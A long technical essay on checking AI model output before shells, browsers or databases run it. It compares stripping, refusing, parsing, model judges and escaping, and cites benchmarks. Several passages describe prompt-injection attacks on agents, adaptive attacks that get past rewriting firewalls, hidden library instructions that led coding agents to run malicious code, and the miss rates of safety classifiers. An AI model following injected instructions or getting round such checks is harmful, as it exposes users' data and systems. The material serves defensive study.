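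A denylist instead searches for known bad fragments and lets the surrounding text through to the interpreter without establishing what it is. The clinic's regex for appointment times is much closer to the LangSec ideal because it describes the complete input. The shell itself falls short of the ideal because it executes the first command in a script before parsing the second, so it may run nine lines before it finds a syntax error on the tenth.

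LangSec also requires the checker and the interpreter to use the same grammar, although for rich languages no general method can prove that two parsers agree on every input. Using the interpreter's own parser can reduce the risk of a mismatch. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a checker that does this to find mistakes in agents' shell commands. The checker runs Bash in a mode that parses a command without executing it, then looks up whether the named program exists on the computer. On a benchmark of 9,930 commands for 482 installed tools, these two checks caught half of the faulty commands and rejected no valid ones.

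The checker's third test is whether a command's options exist. Bash can't check this, so the checker builds a list of options from each tool's help pages. Gaps in that list caused the false positives. The two tests that relied on the system's own tools produced none, as LangSec would predict. But the benchmark measured whether commands were correctly formed, not whether they were safe, and a correctly formed Bash command can still delete every appointment.

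Liu and colleagues' checker blocks a command that it can't parse only if the text also contains signs of high risk. A LangSec purist would refuse every such command, including unusual but harmless ones that the checker's parser doesn't support. The less strict rule interrupts less work, but some text then reaches the shell without the checker having parsed it.

A developer can avoid much of this trade-off by asking the model only for something simpler than a command, such as an appointment time, and having the clinic's program write the reminder. The model's text would never reach a shell, so quotation marks, variables and links would have no special meaning. This approach doesn't suit a coding agent whose users want it to run whatever commands the job needs, because the agent must be able to use the full shell language.

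## What changes when text is removed instead of refused

Stripping would be flawed even if every rule matched exactly what its author intended, because the interpreter receives a text that the model didn't write and that nothing has checked.

### How one pass can create a match

Suppose a model's reply contains the line `ecechoho "Clinic at 9:00"`. No common program is named `ecechoho`, so a shell would report an error and print no reminder. Rule A matches the "echo" in the middle of the word. Deleting it joins the remaining "ec" and "ho", so the shell receives `echo "Clinic at 9:00"`. The filter has turned a line that would have failed into the working command its author wanted to stop.

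Let S(t) be the text that remains when the filter scans a text t once from left to right, deletes every match and joins the remaining pieces. For rule A:

    S(ecechoho) = echo
    S(S(ecechoho)) = S(echo) = empty text

A function is idempotent if applying it twice always gives the same result as applying it once, so S isn't idempotent. A second pass of stripping shortens the text if a match remains and otherwise changes nothing, so stripping is idempotent only if the first pass never leaves a match.

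MITRE's *CWE-182*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the general fault as filtering that "collapses" data into an unsafe value. Several of its examples are path filters that deleted part of a long string and left `../`, the path to the folder above. In another, a filter removed a `<script>` tag nested inside a second one. MITRE recommends allowlists but says denylists can still help detect possible attacks and decide what to reject outright, so the same patterns may be acceptable for refusing text but unsafe for editing it.

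One remedy in GitHub's *Incomplete multi-character sanitization*, a guide to finding this fault in code, is to repeat the pass until nothing changes. The repetition must end, because every pass that changes the text deletes at least one match, which for rule A is four characters long. After k such passes, a text of n characters has at most n − 4k left. That number can't be negative, so k is at most n/4. Some texts reach this limit. The eight characters of `ecechoho` need two passes, and the twelve of `ececechohoho` need three. The proof relies on the text getting shorter. If the filter replaced each match with `[echo removed]`, every pass would find a new match and the repetition would never end.

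GitHub also suggests matching single characters, because deleting every `<` can't create a new one. But the reader then loses every less-than sign, and the method doesn't help with `echo`, since none of its letters is suspicious alone.

When the repetition ends, the developer knows only that rule A no longer matches. Commands that the rule never covered, such as `printf`, are still there, and deletion can produce new ones. For example, removing "echo" from `dechoate`, which is not a shell command, leaves the command `date`.

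With several rules, the order matters too. If rule B runs first on `/eechotc/timezone`, it finds no match, and rule A then deletes `echo` and leaves `/etc/timezone`. If rule A runs first, rule B deletes the resulting path. A developer who relies on repetition therefore has to repeat the whole list of rules, not each rule separately.

*Fast and Precise Sanitizer Analysis with BEK*, by Hooimeijer, Livshits and colleagues, describes a language for writing sanitisers (functions that delete or rewrite dangerous text) and a tool that checks their properties mathematically. About 79% of the sanitisers tested were idempotent, meaning a second pass changed nothing further, and only 28.6% gave the same result whichever order they were applied in. Many of them rewrite characters instead of deleting them, so these figures aren't failure rates for stripping, but they suggest that developers can't assume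 either property. An earlier analysis had found a large web application that often applied the same non-idempotent sanitisers twice.

Another program can cause the same fault after the filter has finished. If the filter finds no match in `ecého` and passes it to an old program that silently drops accented letters, the result is `echo`. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, gives a Python example in which dropping a Chinese character turns a harmless string into a working `<script>` tag. MITRE advises canonicalising the text, or converting it to a standard form, before checking it.

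### What a marker fixes and what it breaks

People who write standards for text have had the same argument about corrupted characters. Sivonen, a Mozilla developer, asked the Unicode Consortium to stop presenting deletion as an acceptable response in *Feedback related to taking security considerations into account in informative statements* (2018). If a program deletes the bad characters, the text on either side can join to form code. In the internet standard *RFC 9839*, Bray and Hoffman call silent deletion "a known security risk" and recommend either rejecting the text or replacing the bad character with a placeholder.

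Replacing the match with a placeholder solves the `ecechoho` problem, since the string becomes `ec{COMMAND}ho`. One pass is enough for rule A. The text on either side of the placeholder contains no match, and any new match would have to span the placeholder and include a brace, which "echo" doesn't contain.

The interpreter may treat the marker itself as syntax, however. Suppose a filter masks paths with `<PATH>`, and the model writes `cat /etc/timezone notes.txt` to display two files. The shell receives `cat <PATH> notes.txt` and treats the angle brackets as redirections, with input from a file named `PATH` and output to `notes.txt`. If `PATH` exists, the command overwrites the notes.

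Masking also removes details that the next program needs, such as the name of the file to open. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) measured this effect for text going to a model rather than coming from it, by masking private details in what an agent sends. With generic placeholders, the agents' task success fell to 2.5%. SlotGuard uses labelled placeholders that keep the structure of a path, and restores the real values only on the user's machine. With this method, success stayed close to its level without masking. This works for privacy because the local program is allowed to have the real path. A command filter can't use the same method, because restoring a forbidden command before the shell runs it would undo the filtering.

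### Code that still runs

Deleting part of a script often causes an error, which at least shows that something went wrong. The worse case is a script that still runs and does something else. This one makes a backup of some notes, unless a backup already exists:

    test -e backup.txt && echo "Backup exists" && exit
    cp notes.txt backup.txt

`&&` runs the next command only if the previous one succeeded. If `backup.txt` exists, the first line prints a message and stops the script. Otherwise, the second line copies the notes. The table shows what happens in Bash when a backup exists and rule A matches the `echo`.

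| Filter's action | What reaches Bash | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | The original script | The script prints the message and stops, and the old backup survives |
| Strip the match | A first line with `"Backup exists"` where a command should be | Bash reports an unknown command, skips `exit` and overwrites the backup |
| Strip the whole line | Only the `cp` line | Bash overwrites the backup with no error |
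| Mask the match | A first line with `{COMMAND}` in place of `echo` | Bash reports an unknown command, skips `exit` and overwrites the backup |
| Refuse the reply | Nothing | The old backup survives |
| Escape the reply | The script as quoted text, passed to a command that the developer chose | Bash prints or stores the script without running it, and the old backup survives |

A visible marker warns a person who reads the script, but it doesn't protect the backup. Testing may not reveal the fault. In a folder with no backup, `test` fails and Bash skips the rest of the line, so all three altered scripts copy the notes correctly and without an error.

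Refusing avoids the damage but loses the whole reply, including the first backup that the user may have wanted. Escaping rewrites special characters so that the interpreter treats them as ordinary text. It keeps every word, but it suits only output that nobody wants to run, because a coding agent that escaped all its commands would do nothing. These results support NVIDIA's advice to reject a reply instead of removing the matching text, at least where a program will execute what is left.

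### Lessons from browser filters

Browser makers tried both stripping and refusing for about a decade. Their filters targeted links containing JavaScript that a carelessly written website would copy into its page, where the browser would run it. The filters compared the link with the page and disabled any script that appeared in both.

*Regular Expressions Considered Harmful in Client-Side XSS Filters* (Bates, Barth and Jackson, 2010) showed how an attacker could choose what a filter disabled. Internet Explorer 8's filter changed one letter in a suspicious script tag so that the browser would skip the script. If an attacker put a copy of the site's own security script in a link to the site, the filter disabled the genuine script on the page. Bates and colleagues used a similar trick to disable a Facebook style sheet that kept third-party content inside a small box, and could then display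 a fake login page. Changing the page before the browser parsed it could also make the browser treat later data as code.

Their own filter, which Google adopted in Chrome as XSS Auditor, did not change the page's text and instead blocked individual scripts after parsing. This preserved the page's structure, but the remaining scripts still ran. Braun's *Chrome switching the XSSAuditor to filter mode re-enables old attack* describes a page that loads a security library and then runs a script that assumes the library is present. An attacker could make the filter remove the library, and the script would run without it, much as the copy runs without its check in the backup example.

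West (2016), in *Intent to Ship*, proposed that Chrome block the whole page instead, and described removing scripts as "in some ways the worst of all possible worlds". The change seemed likely to cause little disruption, because the filter was removing scripts in fewer than one in 100,000 page views. But blocking let an attacker put a guess about a page's contents in a link and confirm the guess if Chrome blocked the page. After researchers published this attack, Chrome went back to removing scripts, according to PortSwigger's *Researcher demonstrates how filter-by-default can introduce further problems for user security*, and another researcher soon found a way to abuse that too.

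*Intent to Deprecate and Remove* (Sepez, 2019) announced the end of the filter. It listed bypasses, leaks and broken legitimate sites, and added, "Once detected, there's nothing good to do." According to the Chromium Projects' *XSS Auditor*, the filter was fully removed in Chrome 78.

The case against stripping also applies to AI output. Someone who knows the rules and can influence a script may be able to get a forbidden word into the line that holds a safety check, so that the filter removes the check. The case against refusing is weaker for AI output, because the browser leak needed an attacker who could test guesses against another person's page. When a filter refuses a reply, usually only the user who asked for it finds out, although a hostile user does learn that a rule matched.

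### Text that arrives in pieces

Chat products often display a reply while the model is still writing it, so the filter receives the text in chunks. If one chunk ends with `ec` and the next begins with `ho "Clinic at 9:00"`, neither chunk contains a match, but the reader sees the whole command.

If no match can be longer than m characters, the filter can hold back the last m − 1 characters it has received and search them together with the next chunk. An unfinished match is at most m − 1 characters long and lies at the end of the text, so the filter hasn't released any of it. For rule A, m is 4 and the filter holds back three characters. When the reply ends, the filter searches and releases whatever is left. A rule that matches only whole words needs one more character, because the filter can't distinguish "echo" from the start of "echoes" until it receives the next letter.

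*Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) uses a coarser version to catch planted strings whose appearance in a reply reveals a leak. Its buffer holds at least as many tokens (the word fragments a model produces) as the longest planted string, and it releases each block only after searching it together with the next one.

Some patterns have no maximum length. Red Hat's `enter .* mode` can match "enter" in the first sentence of a long paragraph and "mode" in the last. Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, proves that no fixed buffer is enough for such patterns, because a reply can always have more characters between the two words than the buffer holds. To keep every part of a possible match from the reader, the filter may have to hold the whole reply, since "mode" could be its last word.

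Detecting the match takes much less memory. Frost's filter records how far each possible match has progressed instead of storing the text, and checks this record before releasing each chunk. It withholds the chunk that completes a match but can't take back the chunks it has already released. In 101,653 test cases, it always made the same decisions as a filter that searched the whole text again after every chunk. With 64-character chunks, it processed a 16,384-character reply in 30 milliseconds, while the other filter took 97. It was slower with 512-character chunks, taking 29 milliseconds to the other filter's 12.

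Frost's filter also checks for whole-word matches using only the text received so far. If a chunk ends in "shape", the word counts as complete even if the next chunk begins with "s". The same reply can therefore pass or fail depending on where its chunks end.

Repeated stripping is harder still to combine with streaming. In `ececechohoho`, the filter can't determine whether to delete the first "ec" until the last "ho" arrives, and deeper nesting can make that distance arbitrarily long. Although rule A matches only four characters, no fixed-size buffer can guarantee the same result as stripping the complete text.

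Longer buffers make the reader wait. *SentGuard* (2026), which uses a trained model instead of patterns, holds back one sentence at a time and checks it while the main model writes the next. Checking every token would require a call to the guard model for each one, often before a thought is complete, while checking only the finished reply would be too late to interrupt it. This trade-off matters less for an agent that runs commands, because its program can wait for the complete command before passing it to a shell. The filter can then search the full text with little extra delay.

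## The case for parsing commands or asking a model to judge them

Once the software running an agent has a complete command, it can work out which program will run and which files that program will touch, or ask a second model whether the command fits what the user wanted. People who favour these methods accept most of the case against pattern filters. They think a filter fails because it uses too little of the available information, and that a checker using more of it would miss fewer harmful commands and block fewer harmless ones.

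### Parsing the command

CARE, Liu and colleagues' checker, shows how much a program can establish about a command without running it. It checks shell commands one at a time, just before the agent would execute them. It converts each command to a standard form, then parses it into a syntax tree, which records which words name commands, which are arguments, and which commands sit inside others. For `echo "Today is $(date)"`, the tree contains `date` as a command inside an argument of `echo`.

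CARE then gives the command four scores between 0 and 1.

| Score | What it measures | Some default values |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | How risky this kind of command is | 0 for displaying a file, 0.15 for copying one, 0.40 for a network transfer, 1 for wiping a disk |
| Path | Which files the command touches, and whether it reads or writes | 0.10 for reading an ordinary system file, 0.70 for writing to one, 0.85 for reading or writing a file of secrets |
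| Pattern | Whether the command matches any of 139 known risky patterns | The rule's confidence, multiplied by 1, 0.85 or 0.60 depending on where the rule came from |
| Structure | Whether the syntax itself is a warning sign | 0.05 for sending one command's output to another, 0.60 for a substitution inside a substitution, 1 for sending output to a shell to run |

The pattern score is close to an ordinary denylist, except that rules from public catalogues of attack techniques count for more than rules Liu and colleagues wrote. If a command involves several paths, patterns or structures, CARE uses the highest score of each type. The meaning score starts from a base value for the command's name and rises if the options or targets make the command riskier.

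A weighted sum combines the four:

    score = 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

By default, CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15, denies one that scores 0.35 or more, and issues a warning for anything in between. Liu and colleagues tuned these thresholds on one set of commands and tested them on another. They describe the total score as a rule of thumb that people can audit, not as the probability of harm.

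A warning leads straight to a denial if the command writes to a protected system path, touches a file of secrets, strongly matches a rule from a public catalogue, or has a meaning score of at least 0.7 in a high-risk class. Without that last condition, a command that wiped a disk could score as little as 0.30 and get only a warning. A language model reviews the remaining warnings. It receives the command, the total score and the names of the matching rules, and is instructed to answer "DANGEROUS" unless it is confident that the command is routine and reversible.

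Liu and colleagues trace this harmless command through the whole process:

    rsync -avz ./build/ admin@gpu01:/data/

The command copies a folder named `build` to another computer. Canonicalisation leaves the command unchanged. It scores 0.40 for meaning because it is a network transfer. It scores 0 for both protected paths and suspicious structure because it has neither. It matches a rule about copying files between computers, which gives it a pattern score of 0.75.

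    score = 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.345

The command's score is 0.005 below the threshold for denial, so it gets a warning instead. None of the conditions for an immediate denial applies, so the model reviews the command. It answers "SAFE", and the copy goes ahead.

CARE's tables also score reading and writing differently, a distinction rule B doesn't make. The command `cat /etc/timezone` scores 0 for meaning and 0.10 for path. If no pattern matches, the total is 0.03 and CARE allows it. Copying another file over `/etc/timezone` scores 0.70 for path, which is enough on its own for a warning. Because the command writes to a protected path, CARE denies it without calling the model.

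The tables also show that CARE, like a denylist, can let through commands it doesn't recognize. A command whose name isn't on its list of about 250 gets 0.35 for meaning. If nothing else about the command looks suspicious, the total is 0.105, and CARE allows it. A clinic's own program named `remind` would run without a warning, whether it prints a message or deletes old appointments. A stricter setting lowers the first threshold to 0.10, and `remind` would then get a warning.

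Liu and colleagues switched off parts of CARE one at a time to see which mattered. They measured the effect with F1, a score out of 100 that rises as more harmful commands are caught and falls with false alarms. With the full set of scores, F1 was 85. It fell to 58 without the meaning score, 68 without the path score and 75 without the pattern rules. Removing the syntax tree and the structure score lowered it by less than 2 points. So most of CARE's advantage on this test came from information about what commands do and which files are sensitive. Grammar alone contributed little, although Liu and colleagues still consider it important for splitting up commands that contain other commands.

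The model also played a small part. Of 549 test commands, 117 got a warning, and CARE denied 94 of those at once. The model reviewed the other 23 and allowed three, all harmless `rsync` copies. Because it reviews only commands that got a warning, the model can allow a harmless command that would otherwise be blocked, but it can't catch a harmful one that has already passed. CARE let through about a quarter of the harmful commands in this test. In a separate test on attack commands that the same model had written, the model approved some that CARE would have blocked without it.

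This arrangement keeps the average delay low. Half of the commands took at most 0.25 milliseconds, and the slowest 1% took 50 milliseconds or more because they had to wait for the model.

### Classifying commands by consequence

Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, describe a checker that uses categories instead of a sum. Both work for Pheo, the company that makes it. Their resolver places each command in one of 33 consequence classes, such as writing documentation, changing a program's dependencies, reading credentials or destroying data. Each class has a severity rank and a test for whether a command belongs to it. If c is the command, the resolver's answer ρ(c) is:

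    ρ(c) = the most severe class whose test matches c
    ρ(c) = shell_exec, if no test matches

The resolver gives a line the most severe class found in it, so a line that updates a help page and then deletes a folder counts as destructive. In a weighted sum, several harmless features can dilute a dangerous one, which is why CARE needs extra conditions for immediate denial. The resolver avoids this problem and has no weights to tune.

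Most of the work is in the tests, which check both whether a word is present and where it is in relation to the command. A web address counts as evidence of a remote installation only if it appears where the install command would use it. Taneja and Weber became strict about this after three faults in one test. A web address in documentation had triggered a match with an install command hundreds of characters away.

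After a command is classified, the operator still decides whether to permit it. A small start-up may let its agents download a vendor's installer and run it in one step, while a bank may forbid this for the same installer. Neither could set its policy just by asking whether the installer is malicious.

Taneja and Weber tested this distinction on skills, which are sets of written instructions that agents follow for particular tasks. A public registry's three scanners and model judge had all rated 29,257 skills clean. The resolver found that 705 of them included instructions for an action that many operators forbid. Taneja and Weber checked 100 of these by hand and found that 92 were correct detections, none of which showed signs of malice. The total overstates how common the practice is, because one company published 506 of the 705, all with the same installation line.

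They also found a reason to check commands just before they run instead of checking the instructions in advance. An agent that followed 39 skills issued 144 commands, and only two appeared word for word in the instructions. About a third of the commands belonged to a class not found in any of the instructions' code blocks, although these were all in the general class `shell_exec` rather than a more severe one.

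The resolver differs most from CARE in the general class. It would put the unfamiliar command `remind` in `shell_exec` and hold it until a person approved it. This is safer than letting the command run, but it creates a lot of work. In a trial with 53 skills, the system stopped the agent 170 times, 145 of them for commands in the general class.

To reduce the interruptions, the system stops asking about a class of action on a particular resource after ten approvals in a row. It never does this for the 13 most severe classes. Taneja and Weber argue that ten is too few, and the arithmetic is short. If an agent's actions fail independently at a rate ε, the probability of N successes in a row is (1 − ε)^N. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that N clean runs leave open at 95% confidence:

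    (1 − ε)^N = 0.05

The product uses N = 10, which gives an ε of 0.259. Ten clean runs are therefore consistent with an agent that fails a quarter of the time, and it would take 59 to rule out a failure rate above 5%. Even 59 may mislead the operator, because a person reviewed every run and the record partly reflects that person's care, while the next step is to remove the reviewer.

CARE and the resolver each judge one command at a time, so neither can recognise harm that arises only from a sequence of commands. A download and a later command that runs a file with an ordinary name may each be harmless on their own. Taneja and Weber accept that better tests won't fix this. This limitation is one reason their resolver recognised only about half of the rewritten commands in their benchmark, averaged over the rewriting techniques.

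### Asking a model

Whether a command is harmful can depend on information that isn't in the command. Suppose the clinic's agent copies a list of appointments to a shared folder. If the receptionist asked for this, the agent is doing its job, but if the instruction came from a web page, the same command is a privacy breach. A parser would build the same syntax tree in both cases. A model that also receives the receptionist's request might detect the difference, but CARE's model can't, because it receives neither the request nor the conversation.

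A model can rewrite text as well as judge it. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, placed two rewriting models between an agent and its tools and called them firewalls. The Minimizer receives the user's request, a description of the tool and the arguments the agent proposes to send, and removes private information that the task doesn't need from those arguments. The Sanitizer removes suspicious instructions from the tool's reply before the agent reads it.

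On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, attacks succeeded 57.7% of the time against an agent with no defence. The Minimizer reduced this to 18.2% and the Sanitizer to zero. The Sanitizer also stopped every attack on a second benchmark and nearly every attack on a third. On the fourth, Agent Security Bench, 16.3% of attacks still succeeded, which Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute to how that benchmark counts successes.

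The model that filters the agent's input therefore performed best. The Minimizer, which is the closer of the two to an output filter, left almost a third of the attacks working and also interfered with ordinary tasks. With no attack under way, the agent completed 83% of its tasks undefended, 70% with the Minimizer, and 58% with both firewalls.

After getting near-perfect scores, Bhagwatkar and colleagues looked for faults in the benchmarks and found several. Agent Security Bench added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent hadn't chosen them, then counted any use of those tools as a successful attack. When the agent could choose freely, the attack success rate against an undefended agent dropped from about 74% to 9%. In some AgentDojo tasks, the attack overwrote information that the agent needed, such as the amount on a bill, so even an agent that ignored the attack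 couldn't have completed the task. InjecAgent, another of the four benchmarks, didn't measure whether the agent remained useful, so a defence that blocked everything would have scored perfectly.

The attacks were also too easy to spot, since many used fixed phrases or formatting. Bhagwatkar and colleagues wrote harder ones that disguised the instruction as ordinary data, then had another model revise those that failed up to ten times using feedback from the defence. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, 30% of attacks got past the Sanitizer, up from zero. A rival defence that uses a model to find and delete injected instructions let through 75.5%.

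None of this tested rewriting on shell commands, and the results may not extend to them. A Minimizer that removes a home address from an email just makes the email shorter, but if it removed an argument from a shell command, the shell would receive a command that the agent hadn't proposed, with the same risks as stripping. A developer would at least need to check the new version before running it.

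Judging a command without changing it avoids that problem, and the strongest evidence for this approach comes from Claude Code. In August 2026, Anthropic began turning on a model judge by default for new sessions on several plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In auto mode, this classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The agent can then try another approach or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand. Deny rules still apply before the classifier, so the judge supplements pattern matching.

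The classifier also gets context that the command doesn't contain. Before the agent sends code to a repository, the classifier checks whether the repository is public or private, because the same command may be routine for a private repository and a leak for a public one. It can also compare an action with the request. When an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, the agent chose a role with full control of the account, and the classifier blocked the action. A denylist could forbid that role everywhere, but it couldn't detect that the role gave more access than the employee had requested.

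Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* presents the judge as an answer to two practical problems. People who have to approve every command stop paying attention, and a sandbox needs new configuration for each new capability. To test the first point, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

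The judge does better than a tired human in this comparison, but 11% of the dangerous commands still passed, so the result doesn't show that the judge is reliable. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, used attacks designed to find the classifier's weak points. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements. Anthropic says some risk remains and still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

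Another of the company's results is weak evidence that the judge works. An outside firm tried 720 times to hijack three Claude models in auto mode and failed every time. But the latest Claude models were hijacked in only 0.09% of such attempts without a judge, so the judge had almost nothing to catch and the test mainly measured the models' own resistance.

In July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, showed that instructions hidden in a software library could make Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run malicious code. This worked even in modes where, according to ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity*, the agents approve their own commands.

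### What a regex can't count

Better methods still have limits, some of them mathematical. A classical regex, limited to the features in the sample filter, can't check whether brackets match if they can be nested to any depth. This matters for shell commands because substitutions can be nested inside one another.

Any classical regex is equivalent to a finite automaton, an imaginary machine with a fixed number of states. The machine reads a text one character at a time, and each character moves it from its current state, which is its only memory, to the next. It accepts or rejects the text according to the state it ends in.

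Suppose such a machine has k states and accepts exactly those texts in which every bracket is matched. We run it separately on k + 1 texts, made of 1, 2, and so on up to k + 1 opening brackets. Since there are more texts than states, at least two texts, of different lengths i and j, must leave the machine in the same state. If we then add i closing brackets to both, the machine must accept both or reject both, because it reads the same characters from the same state. But the first text is now balanced, and the second isn't, because it has j opening brackets and i closing ones. The machine is therefore wrong about one of them, so no such machine exists.

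A parser avoids the problem with a stack, a list that grows at each opening bracket and shrinks at each closing one. Some modern regex engines, such as Perl's, can also handle nesting because they let a pattern refer to itself, so the proof doesn't apply to everything programmers call a regex. The proof also assumes unlimited depth. A filter that rejects anything nested more than ten levels deep needs only 12 states, one for each depth from zero to ten and one for rejection. CARE already treats a substitution inside a substitution as a warning sign. The nesting proof is a good reason to use a parser for complicated commands, but it doesn't show that checking them is hopeless.

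### What no checker can always decide

The more serious limit is on predicting what programs do. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given behavioural property, if some programs have that property and others don't. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, so a checker can always determine whether a script contains the word "echo", but it can't always determine whether the script will ever print the clinic's reminder.

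A two-line script shows why that question is hard:

    python3 search.py
    echo "Clinic at 9:00"

Suppose `search.py` tests one number after another, prints nothing, and stops only if it finds a number with a certain property. The shell runs the second line only after the first has finished, so the reminder appears only if the search ends. A checker that could always predict whether the reminder will appear could therefore tell whether `search.py` will stop, or whether any other silent program put in its place will. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve it for all programs.

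Ideally, a checker would always give an answer, never pass a harmful program and never block a harmless one. Rice's theorem shows that no checker can do all three for arbitrary programs, so every real checker must give up at least one. The table shows what each choice means for the script above, again treating the reminder as harmful.

| What the checker gives up | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Always giving an answer | The checker follows the search and may never finish |
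| Never passing a harmful program | The checker allows the script after a time limit, and the reminder may appear later |
| Never blocking a harmless program | The checker refuses the script, even though the search might have run for ever without printing anything |

A language model is also a program, so asking a model to judge doesn't avoid the theorem. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, which real computers don't have. In principle, a checker could therefore follow a program through every state the computer can be in, but there are far too many states for this to be practical.

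### Refusing what the checker can't settle

Defenders of parsing and judging can fairly reply that a checker doesn't have to decide every case. It can allow only the commands it has shown to be harmless and refuse the rest. Such a checker always answers and never passes a harmful command, so it gives up only the third property, allowing every harmless command. A checker that refused everything would also fit this description, so it matters how many harmless commands a checker refuses.

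For everyday commands, the number may be small. It is easy to establish that an ordinary `date` command shows the date, and listing a folder or displaying a named text file is about as simple. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but it allows methods that work for a large and useful group of them. CARE reached a verdict on 526 of its 549 test commands without consulting a model. Some of those verdicts were wrong because CARE allows a command when it finds too little evidence of danger, which is a weaker test than establishing that the command is safe.

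Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWGUARD*, built a checker that follows the reply more closely. It blocks any action that matches its denylist, allows any action that matches its allowlist, and sends the rest to the user as ambiguous. It also sends the user any command that contains encoded text or seems to have been split up to hide its meaning. When one action involves several elements, such as a command, a file and a web address, it applies the strictest verdict.

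To reduce the number of ambiguous actions, the checker writes extra rules for each task. It derives them from the user's request before the agent uses any outside tool, and the user confirms them. An attacker who controls a web page can't influence the rules because the agent hasn't read the page yet. For the clinic, a request to print tomorrow's appointments could lead to a rule that lets the agent read one file and nothing else in the folder.

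Refusing uncertain cases matters most when there is an attacker, who can choose a command that is hard to judge even if most are easy. If the checker allows commands it can't judge, as CARE does with an unfamiliar command name, the attacker will look for them. If it refuses them, the attacker gains nothing by making a command harder to analyse. The safety of sending them to a person depends on how attentive that person is, and the testers in the Claude Code study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

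Legitimate work also produces hard cases. A coding agent that has just written a program usually tests it with a command such as `python3 report.py`. As with `sh reminder.sh`, the effect depends on what the file contains, which could be any program. A checker that blocked all such commands would stop the agent from testing its own work.

Many people deal with this by allowing everything. In June 2026, 43% of active users of Claude Code in a terminal had a rule that let the agent run any command beginning with the name of an interpreter such as Python. Auto mode suspends these rules and sends each command to the classifier. This is better than no check, but the classifier must then predict what an arbitrary program will do, which no checker can always do correctly.

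## The case for limiting what output can do

Some developers leave the model's text intact and restrict what it can do. If `python3 report.py` can't reach anything valuable when it runs, nobody has to predict what it will do. Developers can fix which characters count as data in the code that passes the text to an interpreter, or use the operating system to limit which files, websites and passwords a running program can reach.

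### What OWASP recommends

OWASP's entry on improper output handling covers how a model's output is passed to other programs. OWASP covers the accuracy of the output separately, under overreliance. Because anyone who can influence the prompt can influence the output, OWASP compares passing output on unchecked to giving users indirect access to the programs that receive it.

| Interpreter | What can go wrong | What OWASP recommends |
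|---|---|---|
| Shell, or a function that runs text as code | It runs an attacker's commands | Validate replies before they reach back-end functions |
| Browser | It runs JavaScript from the reply | Encode the reply for its place on the page, and set a strict content security policy |
| Database | The text changes what a query does | Use parameterised queries |
| File system | A path leads outside the intended folder | Validate replies, as for the shell |
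| Email template | The message carries a phishing attack | Encode the reply for its place in the message |

OWASP's advice is most specific for browsers and databases, which have standard ways of marking text as data. For shells and paths, its advice is only to treat the model like any other user and validate what it sends. The entry leaves room for checking text, and it recommends monitoring output for unusual patterns, which a pattern filter could do without changing the output.

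### Escaping keeps every character

Suppose the clinic's model writes this line for a web page:

    Call us if glucose is <4 & <b>falling</b>.

If the page inserts the line unaltered, the browser treats `<b>` as an instruction and shows "falling" in bold. With a `<script>` tag, it could run a program. HTML escaping replaces five characters (`&`, `<`, `>` and the two kinds of quotation mark) with codes:

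    Call us if glucose is &lt;4 &amp; &lt;b&gt;falling&lt;/b&gt;.

The browser converts the codes back for display, so the patient reads the original line, with the tags shown as plain text. A filter that deleted every `<` would have turned "<4" into "4", which changes the medical advice.

Let E(t) be the escaped form of a text t, and let D be the browser's conversion of the codes back into characters. Then, for every text:

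    D(E(t)) = t

Stripping can't be undone this way. Rule A turns both "echocardiogram" and "cardiogram" into "cardiogram", so no later program can recover which one the model wrote. Escaping also doesn't need a list of dangerous words, because it rewrites every `<` whatever tag follows, including tags not yet invented.

The page has to escape the text exactly once. Escaping it twice would turn `&lt;` into `&amp;lt;`, and the patient would see `&lt;` instead of the less-than sign.

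The right form of escaping also depends on where the text will go, because browsers parse HTML, JavaScript, style rules and web addresses differently. OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet* explains that HTML escaping alone doesn't protect JavaScript stored in an HTML attribute, because the browser reverses the escaping before it runs the JavaScript. OWASP therefore advises escaping text as close as possible to where the page displays it. It also advises against relying on firewalls that search for known attack strings, because people regularly find ways around them.

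Escaping doesn't suit a chat page that needs to show bold text and headings, because the reader would see the tags instead of the formatting. For such pages, OWASP recommends a sanitiser that deletes dangerous HTML and keeps the rest. Sanitising brings back some of the problems of stripping, because a later change to the cleaned text can undo the protection and the sanitiser needs regular updates.

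### Queries and commands with separate values

Databases offer a way to avoid rewriting characters at all. Suppose the model supplies a patient's name, and the clinic's program joins it to a query:

    query = "SELECT time FROM visits WHERE name = '" + name + "'"

The name `O'Brien` causes an error because the database takes the apostrophe as the end of the name. If the model supplies `Ana' OR name = 'Ben`, the query returns the visits of two patients instead of one. A parameterised query has a placeholder where the name will go:

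    query = "SELECT time FROM visits WHERE name = ?"
    run(query, [name])

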